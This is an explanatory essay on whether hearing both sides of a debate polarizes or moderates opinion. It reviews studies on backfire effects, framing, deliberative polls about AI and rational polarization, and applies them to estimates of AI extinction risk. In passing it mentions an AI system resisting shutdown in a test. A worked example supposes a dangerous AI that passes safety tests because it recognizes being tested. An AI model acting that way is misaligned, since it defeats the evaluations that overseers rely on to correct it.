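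The original finding holds up as a description of how people say their views changed, but not of how the evidence affected them. Across all six combinations of reports, people randomly assigned more evidence for deterrence ended up believing in it more, whichever side they had started on. Guess and Coppock got the same answer whether they used people's own reports of change or their actual positions, as long as they compared randomly assigned groups.

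In the replication, people reported moving apart just as much after reading the bare results as after reading the details and criticisms. Supporters reported a combined shift of +3.1 after the results and +2.6 after the details, and opponents reported −3.1 both times. This weakens the evidence from the 1979 figures that bare results move people together while details and criticisms drive them apart. If that contrast was a fluke in a sample of 48 students, debate organizers have less reason to fear long exchanges of criticism.

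### The search for backfire

Wood and Porter tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. They showed people misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction, and asked whether they believed the claims. Poynter (2016) reported on an early version with 8,100 people and 36 topics. A correction backfired on only one topic, the claim about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that had produced the famous 2010 result. When Wood and Porter worded that correction more simply, the backfire disappeared.

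They later extended the work to 52 topics and more than 10,000 people. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly shifted liberals toward the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. Ideology made some difference to how far people moved, but not a large one.

Brendan Nyhan, who reported the original backfire effect with Jason Reifler, now considers it "extremely rare in practice". Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, points out that only two of their five studies found the effect, and that journalists and other scholars stretched the result far beyond what it supported. He and Reifler also worked with Wood and Porter on a study in which correcting Donald Trump's false statement about crime made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever candidate they supported.

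Nyhan argues that false beliefs can last for years even when corrections work, because the effect of a correction fades while party leaders and friendly media keep repeating the claim. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had fallen back to its earlier level. Corrections also miss the people who need them. Among people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check.

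These studies apply only partly to the AI extinction debate. A correction concerns a fact that people can look up, and nobody can look up the probability that AI will kill everyone. Nyhan adds that people often accept a fact and then interpret it to suit their politics, for instance by changing whom they blame, so their opinions about policy may not change. Similarly, a listener could accept that an AI system resisted shutdown in a test and still oppose any new law.

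### Disliking an argument and still learning from it

Much of the case that hearing both sides hardens people's views rests on the low ratings they give to arguments they disagree with. Coppock found the same pattern, but he doesn't think it shows that people have failed to learn.

He illustrates this with the climate skeptics from his earlier example. Suppose they think that only 5% of studies are good, that a good study would almost never find climate change to be real (1%), and that a bad study nearly always would (95%). When a study finds that it is real, Bayes' rule gives them about a 0.05% chance that the study is good. If the same study had found climate change to be a hoax, they would have put the chance at 51%. These ratings are wildly biased, but they follow from the skeptics' beliefs without any wish to reach a particular answer. As before, the skeptics can still move slightly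 toward the study's conclusion.

The same reasoning applies to the extra effort people put into attacking unwelcome arguments, because anyone who thinks an argument is probably bad will find more to criticize in it. Coppock concludes that none of these habits can show whether people engage in motivated reasoning, since people who don't could behave the same way.

Coppock also has an explanation for the polarization that Taber and Lodge measured among their students. In one task, the students chose which arguments to read and mostly chose their own side's, so each group may have moved toward what it read. In a later experiment that Coppock reanalyzes, Redlawsk and colleagues randomly varied how much unwelcome information people saw. Small amounts had no clear effect, and larger amounts moved people toward the information.

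This is a good answer for the task in which students picked their own reading, but not for the one in which every student rated the same eight arguments. In that task, the most knowledgeable students still grew further apart on affirmative action. Coppock can only object that there was no control group, which is a real weakness but doesn't explain the result.

### How small, and how parallel

Coppock estimates that something like an opinion article or a video typically shifts opinion by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. In one experiment, he and two colleagues had people read a *Wall Street Journal* article by Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat tax. In an online sample of 860 people, the article raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. In a sample of 518 policy professionals, including journalists and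 congressional staff, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats.

Coppock presents this as a clear case of parallel persuasion. But Republicans in the online sample already liked the flat tax more than Democrats did, by a little over a point, and the article widened the gap by another 0.6. That widening counts as attitude polarization under the broader definition, even though neither party's average moved backwards. Some of it may come from readers reacting to Paul as a Republican. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues' *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a discussion of Coppock's book by five political scientists, John Sides asked whether movement should be called parallel when an argument moves one party two or three times as far as the other.

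Coppock's weaker claim, that information rarely pushes people backwards, away from the view it supports, has held up in many tests. His stronger claim, that everyone moves by about the same amount, has less support, and he says exceptions are easy to find. The stronger claim matters more for a debate audience, because people's opinions can move further apart without anyone moving backwards.

### Newer evidence on stubborn beliefs

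People with strong ideologies should be the most likely to resist evidence. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. Some of the researchers had argued that conservatives are more rigid, others that the left and right are equally rigid, and others that extremists on both sides are more rigid than moderates. They agreed on the method before collecting data, which made it hard for any of them to pick a test that suited their own theory.

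Across two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read supporting evidence attributed to a university, and rated the statements again. One statement was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Depending on the topic, between 54% and 68% of people moved their ratings toward the evidence.

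Ideology made very little difference. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20 points toward the evidence and conservatives moved 18. In the second, liberals moved 15 and conservatives 13. People with more extreme politics also moved less, but a typical step up in extremity reduced the movement by only 1 to 1.5 points.

Those changes are large compared with Coppock's five points and probably overstate what a debate would do, so the study's finding about who moves is more useful than its finding about how far. Participants rated a claim, read that researchers had confirmed it, and then rated it again, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Bowes and colleagues had no group that rated the statements twice without seeing evidence, and they did not check whether the changes lasted.

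Conversations with AI systems are a harder test because the system can answer each person's own reasons. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person explained the theory and their evidence for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and barely changed among people who chatted about something else. The reduction had not faded two months later.

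Conspiracy theories should be among the beliefs most likely to harden under attack, since believers can treat every rebuttal as part of the plot. The finding that an AI system weakened them anyway is strong evidence that committed people can be persuaded. It is weaker evidence about balanced debates, because the AI system argued for only one side, and on most of these topics that side had nearly all the facts. If a worried listener and a skeptical one each spent an evening with an equally capable opponent, they might well move toward each other instead of in the same direction.

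### How well the objections stand

People who fill in surveys alone have little to lose by changing an answer, because nobody insults them and none of their friends will find out. Guess and Coppock accept this point, and suggest that evidence might still drive people apart where the two sides routinely abuse each other. *Confronting Core Issues* looked for this effect by having the language model GPT-3 write arguments against participants' positions on the political issues they cared about most. It found attitude polarization, but only when the arguments were "contentious and vitriolic".

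That supports the part of the objection about hostility but counts against the part about disagreement alone. Caring about the topic doesn't seem to be enough to cause a backfire either. In the gun control experiment, the closest result to a backfire came from people who said the issue mattered little to them, and it disappeared once Guess and Coppock corrected for the number of groups they had checked.

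Party cues are a more serious problem. Coppock excludes them from his claim, but Sides and another critic, Eunji Kim, doubt that many political messages reach people without them. Coppock's own poll data show that Democrats and Republicans held almost the same views on abortion in the 1970s and 1980s and have moved in opposite directions since. He suggests that party cues might explain the split, or that people may have switched parties to match their views. In either case, an experiment on arguments alone would not have predicted the split.

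Critics are also right that the effects fade. Ten days after reading a persuasive message, people keep about a third to a half of the original change. In the one experiment where Coppock checked again after 30 days, the effect had not shrunk further. This fading makes a single debate less important, but it doesn't support the hardening view, which predicts that people end up further from the message's position than they started. Guess and Coppock followed people for at least ten days in two of their experiments and saw no delayed backfire. The effects may differ for people who hear the arguments many times. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues note in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that scholars have generally assumed the effects of repeated exposure add up.

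The average could also move in the right direction while a small group moves in the wrong one. Guess and Coppock looked for such a group with a statistical model that estimated the effect on each participant from their background and earlier opinions. For information against a policy, the estimated effect was in the wrong direction for about 23% of people, but none of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the model can only find groups that differ on something the researchers measured. In the studies by Bowes and colleagues, between 11% and 25% of people rated a claim as less accurate after reading evidence for it, but these raw counts don't help much because some of those people would have given a lower rating the second time anyway.

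When questions are unreliable, people's answers vary from day to day, and this noise can hide a modest backfire. It also leads researchers to put some people in the wrong camp at the start, which makes the two camps' reactions look more alike than they are. Noise could therefore explain some of the evidence for parallel movement, but not all of it. Using the same kinds of question, Wood and Porter found that liberals and conservatives alike moved toward the facts on more than 80% of the issues tested. A backfire as large as the one reported in 2010 would have been easy to see.

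### What this implies for a debate about AI extinction

On this view, an audience that hears both sides of the AI extinction debate should shift slightly toward whichever side argued better. If the rebuttal was stronger, skeptics might lower their estimate of the risk from 20% to 18%, and worried listeners from 60% to 58%. Both groups would move even though each would probably complain that the other side's speaker was unconvincing. In the equation for testing polarization, c would be small and d close to zero. Ten days later, perhaps one percentage point of the change would remain.

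Guess and Coppock's minimum wage experiment is a rough guide to how people might respond to hearing both sides of the AI debate. People who watched one video on each side wanted a minimum wage 50 or 60 cents higher than people who watched the placebo videos, whether they had started as opponents or supporters. But the videos mentioned specific wages, which may have pulled the answers up, and answers on the seven-point scale showed no clear shift in either group.

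The prediction can't hold exactly in percentage points for everyone, since a listener who starts at 1% can't fall by two points. It also leaves open which arguments are stronger, so a small shift in either direction would fit it. A gap that clearly grows or clearly closes would count against it. If well-informed skeptics and worriers spent weeks answering each other, they should finish about as far apart as they started, with both groups' estimates either a little higher or a little lower.

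## The case that opposing arguments cancel out or moderate

Most persuasion experiments give each person one side of an argument, but people who follow the AI extinction debate seldom hear only one side for long. Some researchers have studied what happens when messages conflict. Some of their results suggest that opposing arguments cancel out, leaving listeners roughly where they started, while others suggest that listeners at both ends move toward the middle.

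### When a strong argument meets a weak one

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran the best-known experiments on this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They studied frames, messages that present an issue in terms of one consideration, such as cost or freedom. Before the main experiment on a proposal to limit urban growth, they asked a separate group to rate how effective various arguments about it were. The group rated preserving open space as a strong argument in favor and economic cost as a strong argument against. The weaker arguments were that denser towns build stronger communities and that the issue was too complicated for voters to decide.

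Chong and Druckman then randomly assigned other people to read different combinations of these arguments, or none, and asked how much they supported the proposal. Strong arguments moved opinion when people read them alone, and weak ones mostly did not. When people read strong arguments from both sides, the effects roughly canceled, and average support ended up close to that of people who had read nothing. When people read a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other, opinion moved toward the strong argument's side. Repeating a weak argument did little to make it more persuasive. In some comparisons, people who read a weak argument alongside a strong opposing one even moved further toward the strong argument's side than people who read the strong argument alone.

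Equal speaking time in a debate about AI doesn't guarantee a balanced result. Suppose the case for worry would raise the average listener's P(doom) by eight points on its own. A good rebuttal might bring it back to where it started, but a poor one might leave it seven points up, or nine if the audience concludes that the skeptics have nothing better to offer. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and found that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation, so hearing both sides doesn't guarantee that the arguments cancel out.

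The claim that strong arguments win is circular if a strong argument is simply one that persuades people. Chong and Druckman reduce this problem by having different people rate the arguments in advance, which turns the claim into a prediction that could fail. Similarly, in their study of mixed evidence, Bardolph and Coulson measured each argument's strength using ratings from 87 earlier readers, whose opinions were about evenly divided. But Chong and Druckman's method measures how compelling an audience finds an argument, and a bad argument can be compelling because it is vivid or familiar.

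Party loyalty can also stop the stronger argument from winning. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) told some people that the two parties were sharply divided on an issue and others that they were not. People tended to follow the stronger argument unless they were told of a sharp division, in which case they tended to follow their party whether its argument was strong or weak. So two equally good speakers might cancel each other out in front of an audience that has never heard what its party thinks about AI, but not a few years later if the parties have become sharply divided over it.

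### What happens when the sides speak at different times

Cancellation also depends on timing. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman compared people who read opposing messages together with people who read them days or weeks apart. One topic was the Patriot Act, which expanded the US government's surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks. One message stressed the threat of terrorism and the other stressed civil liberties. The messages canceled when people read both in one sitting. When people read them about ten days apart, most gave more weight to the second, because the effect of the first had faded.

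Chong and Druckman asked part of their sample to judge, as they read, how much each statement changed their support for the law. These people formed firmer opinions at the start, and the second message moved them less. Someone who decides what to think of a talk about AI while hearing it may therefore be harder to sway later than someone who just listens.

An older experiment found that the delay before people give their answers also matters. In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion*, Miller and Campbell (1959) gave people the two sides of a trial. The side that spoke last did best when the presentations were a week apart and people gave their verdict right after the second. The side that spoke first did best when people heard both without a break and gave their verdict a week later. With other timings, the order made little difference.

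These effects could create disagreement between two people who reason in the same way. For example, both might start at 30%, with a warning adding eight points, a rebuttal subtracting eight, and only three points of any change remaining after ten days. One hears the warning first, rises to 38%, drifts back to 33% over ten days, and then falls to 25% after the rebuttal. The other hears the rebuttal first, falls to 22%, drifts up to 27%, and then rises to 35% after the warning. They end up ten points apart despite hearing the same two arguments. The difference should shrink as the effect of the later message fades, so a researcher who measured opinions only once could easily mistake it for a lasting divide.

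A live debate avoids most of this problem because both sides speak on the same evening. But in the news about AI, a resignation or a frightening test result may dominate one week and a reassuring essay may appear the next, and few readers see both.

### Returning to one's own values

In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault object that earlier framing experiments made people look easy to manipulate because each person heard only one side, whereas in real politics opponents answer each other. One of their experiments asked whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some people heard the question with a reminder of the importance of free speech, some with a reminder of the risk of violence, and some with both.

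People who heard only one reminder tended to lean the way it pointed, including many whose own priorities pointed the other way. Hearing both made people's answers fit their values better. Those who cared most about freedom were more likely to support the rally, and those who cared most about order were more likely to oppose it.

This is easy to confuse with moderation, since the average may barely change in both cases. The invented figures below show support for a law slowing AI development in two groups of equal size, one that values caution most and one that values progress most.

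| What people hear | Caution group | Progress group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 45% | 50% | 10 |
| Only the case for the law | 75% | 65% | 70% | 10 |
| Only the case against it | 35% | 25% | 30% | 10 |
| Both sides, if the arguments cancel | 55% | 45% | 50% | 10 |
| Both sides, if people return to their values | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 |
| Both sides, if people move to the middle | 51% | 49% | 50% | 2 |

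The last three rows have the same average but very different gaps. If Sniderman and Theriault are right, a good debate could push groups apart while helping each listener reach a view that fits their values. This would be most likely on a new topic, where people haven't yet worked out which position their values favor. On an old topic, most people already have, and a debate would mainly undo the effect of the last one-sided message they heard.

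Sniderman and Theriault's finding also applies more naturally to opinions about laws and priorities than to estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. How much risk a society should accept for the sake of medical progress depends partly on what people care about. People's values may influence their estimates of P(doom), but not the probability itself.

Their experiments paired arguments that were both fairly compelling. Chong and Druckman's results suggest that if one argument were much stronger, it would pull many people toward its side, whatever their values. Hearing a second speaker seems to protect people from being swayed by the first only if the second is reasonably good.

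### Speakers who answer the other side

An audience can also hear opposing arguments from a single speaker, and researchers have compared such two-sided messages with one-sided ones since the Second World War. Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis, *Comparing the Persuasiveness of One-Sided and Two-Sided Messages*, found that speakers who state and refute opposing arguments are more persuasive than speakers who ignore them, but speakers who mention them without refuting them are less persuasive.

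Daniel O'Keefe reached the same conclusion with more data in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999). Messages that refuted the other side were more persuasive than one-sided messages (an average correlation of about 0.08 across 42 comparisons), while messages that mentioned the other side without refuting it were less persuasive (about −0.05 across 65 comparisons). Both effects are small, since a correlation of 0.08 is roughly the difference between persuading 54% of an audience and persuading 46%. Advertising was a partial exception, as ads that admitted a flaw in the product did not seem to be less persuasive. O'Keefe found little sign that the results depended on whether the audience already agreed with the speaker.

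The advantage of covering both sides can be much larger if an opponent speaks later. Lumsdaine and Janis tested this in *Resistance to "Counterpropaganda"* (1953) by playing high school students a recorded program arguing that the Soviet Union would not be able to produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. One version gave only supporting arguments, and the other also discussed opposing arguments. A week later, some students heard a second program that argued against the first.

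| Version of the first program | Net change, no second program | Net change, after second program |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64% | 2% |
| Two-sided | 69% | 61% |

The figures show the percentage of students who moved toward the first program's view, minus the percentage who moved away from it. The two versions worked about equally well until an opponent appeared. The opponent then removed nearly all of the one-sided program's effect but very little of the two-sided program's. This is one old experiment with teenagers, on a question they probably knew little about, so the size of the difference may not hold for other audiences.

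The result complicates the idea that opposing arguments cancel out. Someone who has heard only warnings about AI may quickly stop believing them after hearing a competent skeptic, and someone who has heard only dismissals may be swayed just as easily the other way. But if a worried speaker has already explained and answered the skeptics' best points, a later skeptical talk may change little. Whoever speaks first can gain a lasting advantage by describing and answering the opponent's case.

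### Talking with opponents and talking with friends

People mostly listen during a debate and talk afterwards, and whom they talk to matters a great deal. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups. Each group drew its members from one city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussions.

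The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. People within each group also came to agree more with each other. Psychologists call this group polarization, the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after talking together.

A common explanation for why like-minded groups become more extreme is that members know mostly arguments for their own side, and each knows some that the others don't. If six people each know three reasons to worry about AI and one reason not to, each will probably leave the discussion with several new reasons to worry. Another is that people want to be seen as good members of the group, so they strengthen their own view when they discover that others hold it more strongly.

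The first explanation fits parallel updating as well as it fits the hardening view. Each group in Colorado heard mostly one side and moved toward it, as people do when they read a one-sided article. The experiment doesn't show what the same people would have done if they had heard both sides in full, because liberals and conservatives held separate discussions. It also had no group that answered the questions twice without discussion.

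Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, are designed to avoid these conditions. Organizers survey a representative sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, and put them in mixed small groups with a moderator. Participants question experts who disagree with each other and then retake the survey in private. They don't have to reach a joint verdict, which removes some of the pressure to conform.

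The poll most relevant to polarization is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided them beforehand. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. A control group answered the same questions without attending, so the news or regression to the mean is unlikely to have produced changes this large.

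This is moderation on a larger scale than any short persuasion experiment has approached. But besides hearing arguments, participants ate with their opponents, read a briefing book and spent days in a setting where politeness was expected. People willing to give up a weekend to talk politics with strangers may also be unusually open to persuasion. The result shows that opposed groups can converge under good conditions, but not how much the arguments contributed.

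Other deliberative polls have produced less dramatic results. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 21 of them, tracking how each small group's opinions changed on each issue, for a total of 2,601 combinations of group and issue. It found no regular tendency for groups to move toward the extreme they had started nearer to. If anything, they moved very slightly toward the middle. This is strong evidence that discussion by itself doesn't polarize people, but it gives little reason to expect the large convergence of 2019 every time.

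### Deliberative polls about AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these polls on AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the most informative one, which the lab organized with Meta over a weekend in October 2023. In Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, 1,545 people discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. They met by video on a platform that managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet participants and stepped in when people were uncivil. Each proposal came with arguments for and against. A control group of 1,108 people only filled in the two surveys.

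| Country | Participants | Said AI has a positive impact, before → after | Had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% → 81.7% | 62.0% → 74.3% |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% → 61.0% | 61.7% → 69.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% → 74.6% | 64.2% → 73.6% |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% → 54.4% | 59.5% → 71.3% |

Participants became somewhat more positive about AI in all four countries. But more of them also agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, with increases of more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Fewer came to believe that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically. Participants seem to have accepted some criticisms and rejected others, as they might if they were weighing each argument separately.

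The percentages in the table can't show whether people polarized, because an average can rise while the gap between groups grows. Chang and colleagues offer a better clue by comparing people who had used chatbots before the event with people who had not. Where the two groups differed, the non-users were generally more cautious, and the gaps generally narrowed because both groups moved toward each other. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation than usual, because the researchers sorted people by their chatbot experience and not by their first answers.

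Arguments may not have caused all of the change. Many participants tried a chatbot for the first time between the surveys, and some may have warmed to AI because they found it useful. The table also shows changes among participants without comparing them with the control group. Only about 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, compared with about 74% of those invited to complete the control group's second survey, so the two groups may have differed in their interest in AI.

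The proposals dealt with matters such as whether chatbots should disclose that they are bots, use people's past conversations, say offensive things or serve as romantic partners. None concerned catastrophic risk, so someone could change their mind about every one of the proposals without thinking about extinction.

Later forums have also kept to practical questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* announces an October 2024 follow-up on how AI agents should interact with users and personalize their services. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 forum where 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 members, respectively.

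The following month, 503 people in the United States and India considered AI agents, systems that can plan and act for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent acts. This is a middle position on risk, though the risks were a bad purchase or a leaked medical record rather than human extinction.

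Forty citizens met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 and drew up 20 proposals. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents them alongside a survey of 734 residents. The proposals show what the group could agree on, but not whether its members' opinions converged.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly on a subject much closer to extinction. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and the leading AI companies. If its organizers asked members and a control group for their P(doom) before and after the assembly, they could test whether the convergence seen among chatbot users and non-users extends to people who disagree about human survival.

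## The case that reasonable listeners can move apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that people with different background beliefs can hear the same evidence, reason well and still move apart. Psychologists have often taken polarization as a sign that something has gone wrong. The paper quotes Lee Ross, who helped run the 1979 death penalty study, and Craig Anderson, who together called it "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for handling new evidence. Most observers would judge a citizens' assembly on AI the same way if its members ended further apart than they began.

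Their simplest example is a chess game that Smith and Jones have left unfinished. Alice and Bob glance at the board and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she reasonably concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he just as reasonably concludes that Jones is better.

Jern and colleagues then consider people who agree about how probable the evidence would be in every possible situation and differ only in how likely they think each situation is. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, these people must move in the same direction, because they agree about whether the evidence supports the claim. They can move in opposite directions only if something else also affects the evidence, such as who is playing white.

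If evidence could bring two rational people closer together, the same evidence could move two other rational people with different background beliefs further apart. So it is inconsistent to accept convergence as good reasoning but rule out divergence as bias.

### An AI model passes its safety tests

The following example uses invented numbers. An AI model passes its safety tests, and two listeners hear the news. "Dangerous" here means that AI would cause the kind of catastrophe that P(doom) refers to. V is the claim that tests reveal a model's real aims, and it is independent of whether AI is dangerous. Both listeners agree on these chances of passing:

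| | If tests reveal aims (V) | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Safe AI | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If tests reveal aims, a dangerous AI usually fails. If they don't, a dangerous AI can behave perfectly because it recognizes the test, while a safe one sometimes fails because it is clumsy. The listeners disagree about whether tests reveal aims (V) as well as about the danger. Each listener calculates the chance of a pass by averaging the two columns, weighted by how much they trust tests.

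| Step | Skeptic | Worried listener |
|---|---|---|
| P(doom) before | 10% | 50% |
| Probability of V | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a pass if AI is dangerous | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83 |
| Chance of a pass if AI is safe | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78 | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.27 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.346 | 0.83 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 1.339 |
| Old odds | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.111 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
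| New odds | 0.111 × 0.346 ≈ 0.038 | 1 × 1.339 = 1.339 |
| P(doom) after | 0.038 ÷ 1.038 ≈ 3.7% | 1.339 ÷ 2.339 ≈ 57% |

The gap grows from 40 points to more than 53. Switching to log-odds wouldn't remove it, because the two listeners moved in opposite directions.

Which way a listener moves depends only on their trust in tests, not on their P(doom). After a pass, listeners should become less worried if they give V more than a one-in-three chance and more worried if they give it less. If the two listeners swapped their views about testing, the skeptic's P(doom) would rise from 10% to about 13% and the worried listener's would fall from 50% to about 26%. So the news polarizes an audience only if the people who worry about AI are also the ones who distrust the tests. That seems plausible, since forecasters who disagree about AI risk also tend to hold different views of how the world works.

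Jern and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the 1979 study. Suppose a student is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder but sees only a 20% chance that most experts agree. The student also thinks a study has a 90% chance of getting the right answer if the experts are right, and only a 50% chance if they are wrong. After reading one study on each side, the student's confidence in deterrence should rise to about 88%. The confidence of an opponent with the opposite beliefs should fall from 20% to about 12%. Jern and colleagues claim only that the original results can't rule out that the Stanford students thought this way. Guess and Coppock's randomized version suggests there may have been less polarization to explain.

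Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason like this when they know the relevant facts. They gave 417 people a medical puzzle in which a patient had one of four diseases, divided into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. People said which class they thought more likely, then saw two contradictory test results. For some, the result that contradicted their view pointed to a rare disease, so they had reason to dismiss it and become surer. For others, it pointed to a common disease, so they should have become less sure. A control group saw results that named only the class.

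When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of those who should have become surer did, compared with 22% of the control group. Among those who should have become less sure, 63% did, compared with 39% of the control group. People's background information affected which way they moved, but many still moved the wrong way. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support". The result shows that people can polarize on a topic nobody cares about, which makes it harder to assume that strong feelings are the cause whenever people polarize on a topic like AI.

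### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Taber and Lodge's more knowledgeable students spent longer on arguments they disagreed with. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, argues that the results of this extra scrutiny can be reasonable. He imagines Socrates trying to convince his friend Cebes that people have immortal souls, when Cebes is sure they don't. Cebes could dismiss the argument by reasoning that its conclusion is false, so it must contain a mistake. Kelly considers this dogmatic. But Cebes's suspicion could lead him to read the argument closely and find that a key word changes its meaning halfway through. His prior belief made him look, but he rejects the argument because of the flaw, which would be just as real if a believer in immortality had found it.

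People also look harder for alternative explanations of unwelcome facts. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbor. A supporter of the death penalty may accept deterrence as the explanation, while an opponent looks for another and finds that the neighbor is much poorer. The opponent should then treat the figures as weaker evidence of deterrence than the supporter does, because how strongly a fact supports one explanation depends partly on which others a person knows about.

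A good debate should reduce this source of disagreement. Each speaker points out flaws and alternative explanations that half the audience wouldn't have looked for, so both halves leave knowing about more of them. People who read the same evidence alone don't get this help.

Kelly is stricter than Lord and his colleagues, who saw nothing wrong with giving less credence to studies that conflict with a well-founded belief. He objects that this can make a person's conclusion depend on the order in which they heard the evidence. If two equally reliable experts disagree, someone who believes the first and then discounts the second has let chance decide which one to believe. The Bayesian calculation avoids this because later evidence also changes how much a person should trust what they heard earlier.

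Kelly also concedes that people who know they look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence should be less confident in their long-held beliefs, because they have probably collected more objections to the other side's case than to their own. So even if someone's views diverged through honest scrutiny, learning how that happened should move them partway back.

### When people can see it coming

Jern and colleagues' account can't explain why people can often predict how their own opinions will change, because under it neither listener can expect in advance to become more or less worried on average. In the AI example, the skeptic starts with a P(doom) of 10% and expects a pass with a probability of 72.9% and a failure with a probability of 27.1%. A pass would lower their P(doom) to 3.7% and a failure would raise it to about 27%, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is still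 10%. A failure would also lower the worried listener's P(doom) from 50% to about 31%, leaving the two about four points apart.

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023) points out that people can often predict which way their opinions will move. He knew that a book by Steven Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that one by Thomas Piketty would make him less so. Similarly, someone who moves into a circle of people worried about AI can probably predict that their P(doom) will rise. On the standard Bayesian account, a person with good reason to expect to be more worried next year should already be more worried now.

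Dorst's explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, which leaves people reasonably unsure how they should respond to it. He illustrates this with a word puzzle in which a person sees a string of letters and blanks, such as P?A?ET, that can be completed if a coin lands heads but can't if it lands tails. Someone who spots "planet" knows that the coin landed heads, but someone who finds no word has to wonder whether they missed one.

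In Dorst's simplest model, people find the word half the time when there is one, and their confidence in heads should change as follows:

| What happens | Chance | Reasonable confidence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but the person misses it | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| The person finds the word | 1/4 | 1 |

When a person misses a word, their confidence that the string can be completed should rise to two-thirds, because the string contains faint hints of a word, although the person can't be sure of having noticed them. Every change in confidence is toward the truth, but average confidence rises from 50% to 58% because it is easier to recognize a word than to recognize that there isn't one.

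Dorst tested this by giving one group puzzles that had an answer when a coin landed heads, and another group puzzles that had an answer when it landed tails. Afterward, the first group's average confidence in heads was 57.7%, and the second group's was 36.3%. Other people saw marbles drawn from urns. This evidence was sometimes weak, but its value was clear, and they moved apart much less.

Looking for a flaw in an argument is a similar search. A longtime skeptic of AI risk has learned to spot mistakes in warnings, while a longtime worrier has learned to spot them in rebuttals. Each learns something true from every mistake they find, but after hundreds of arguments their views could be far apart.

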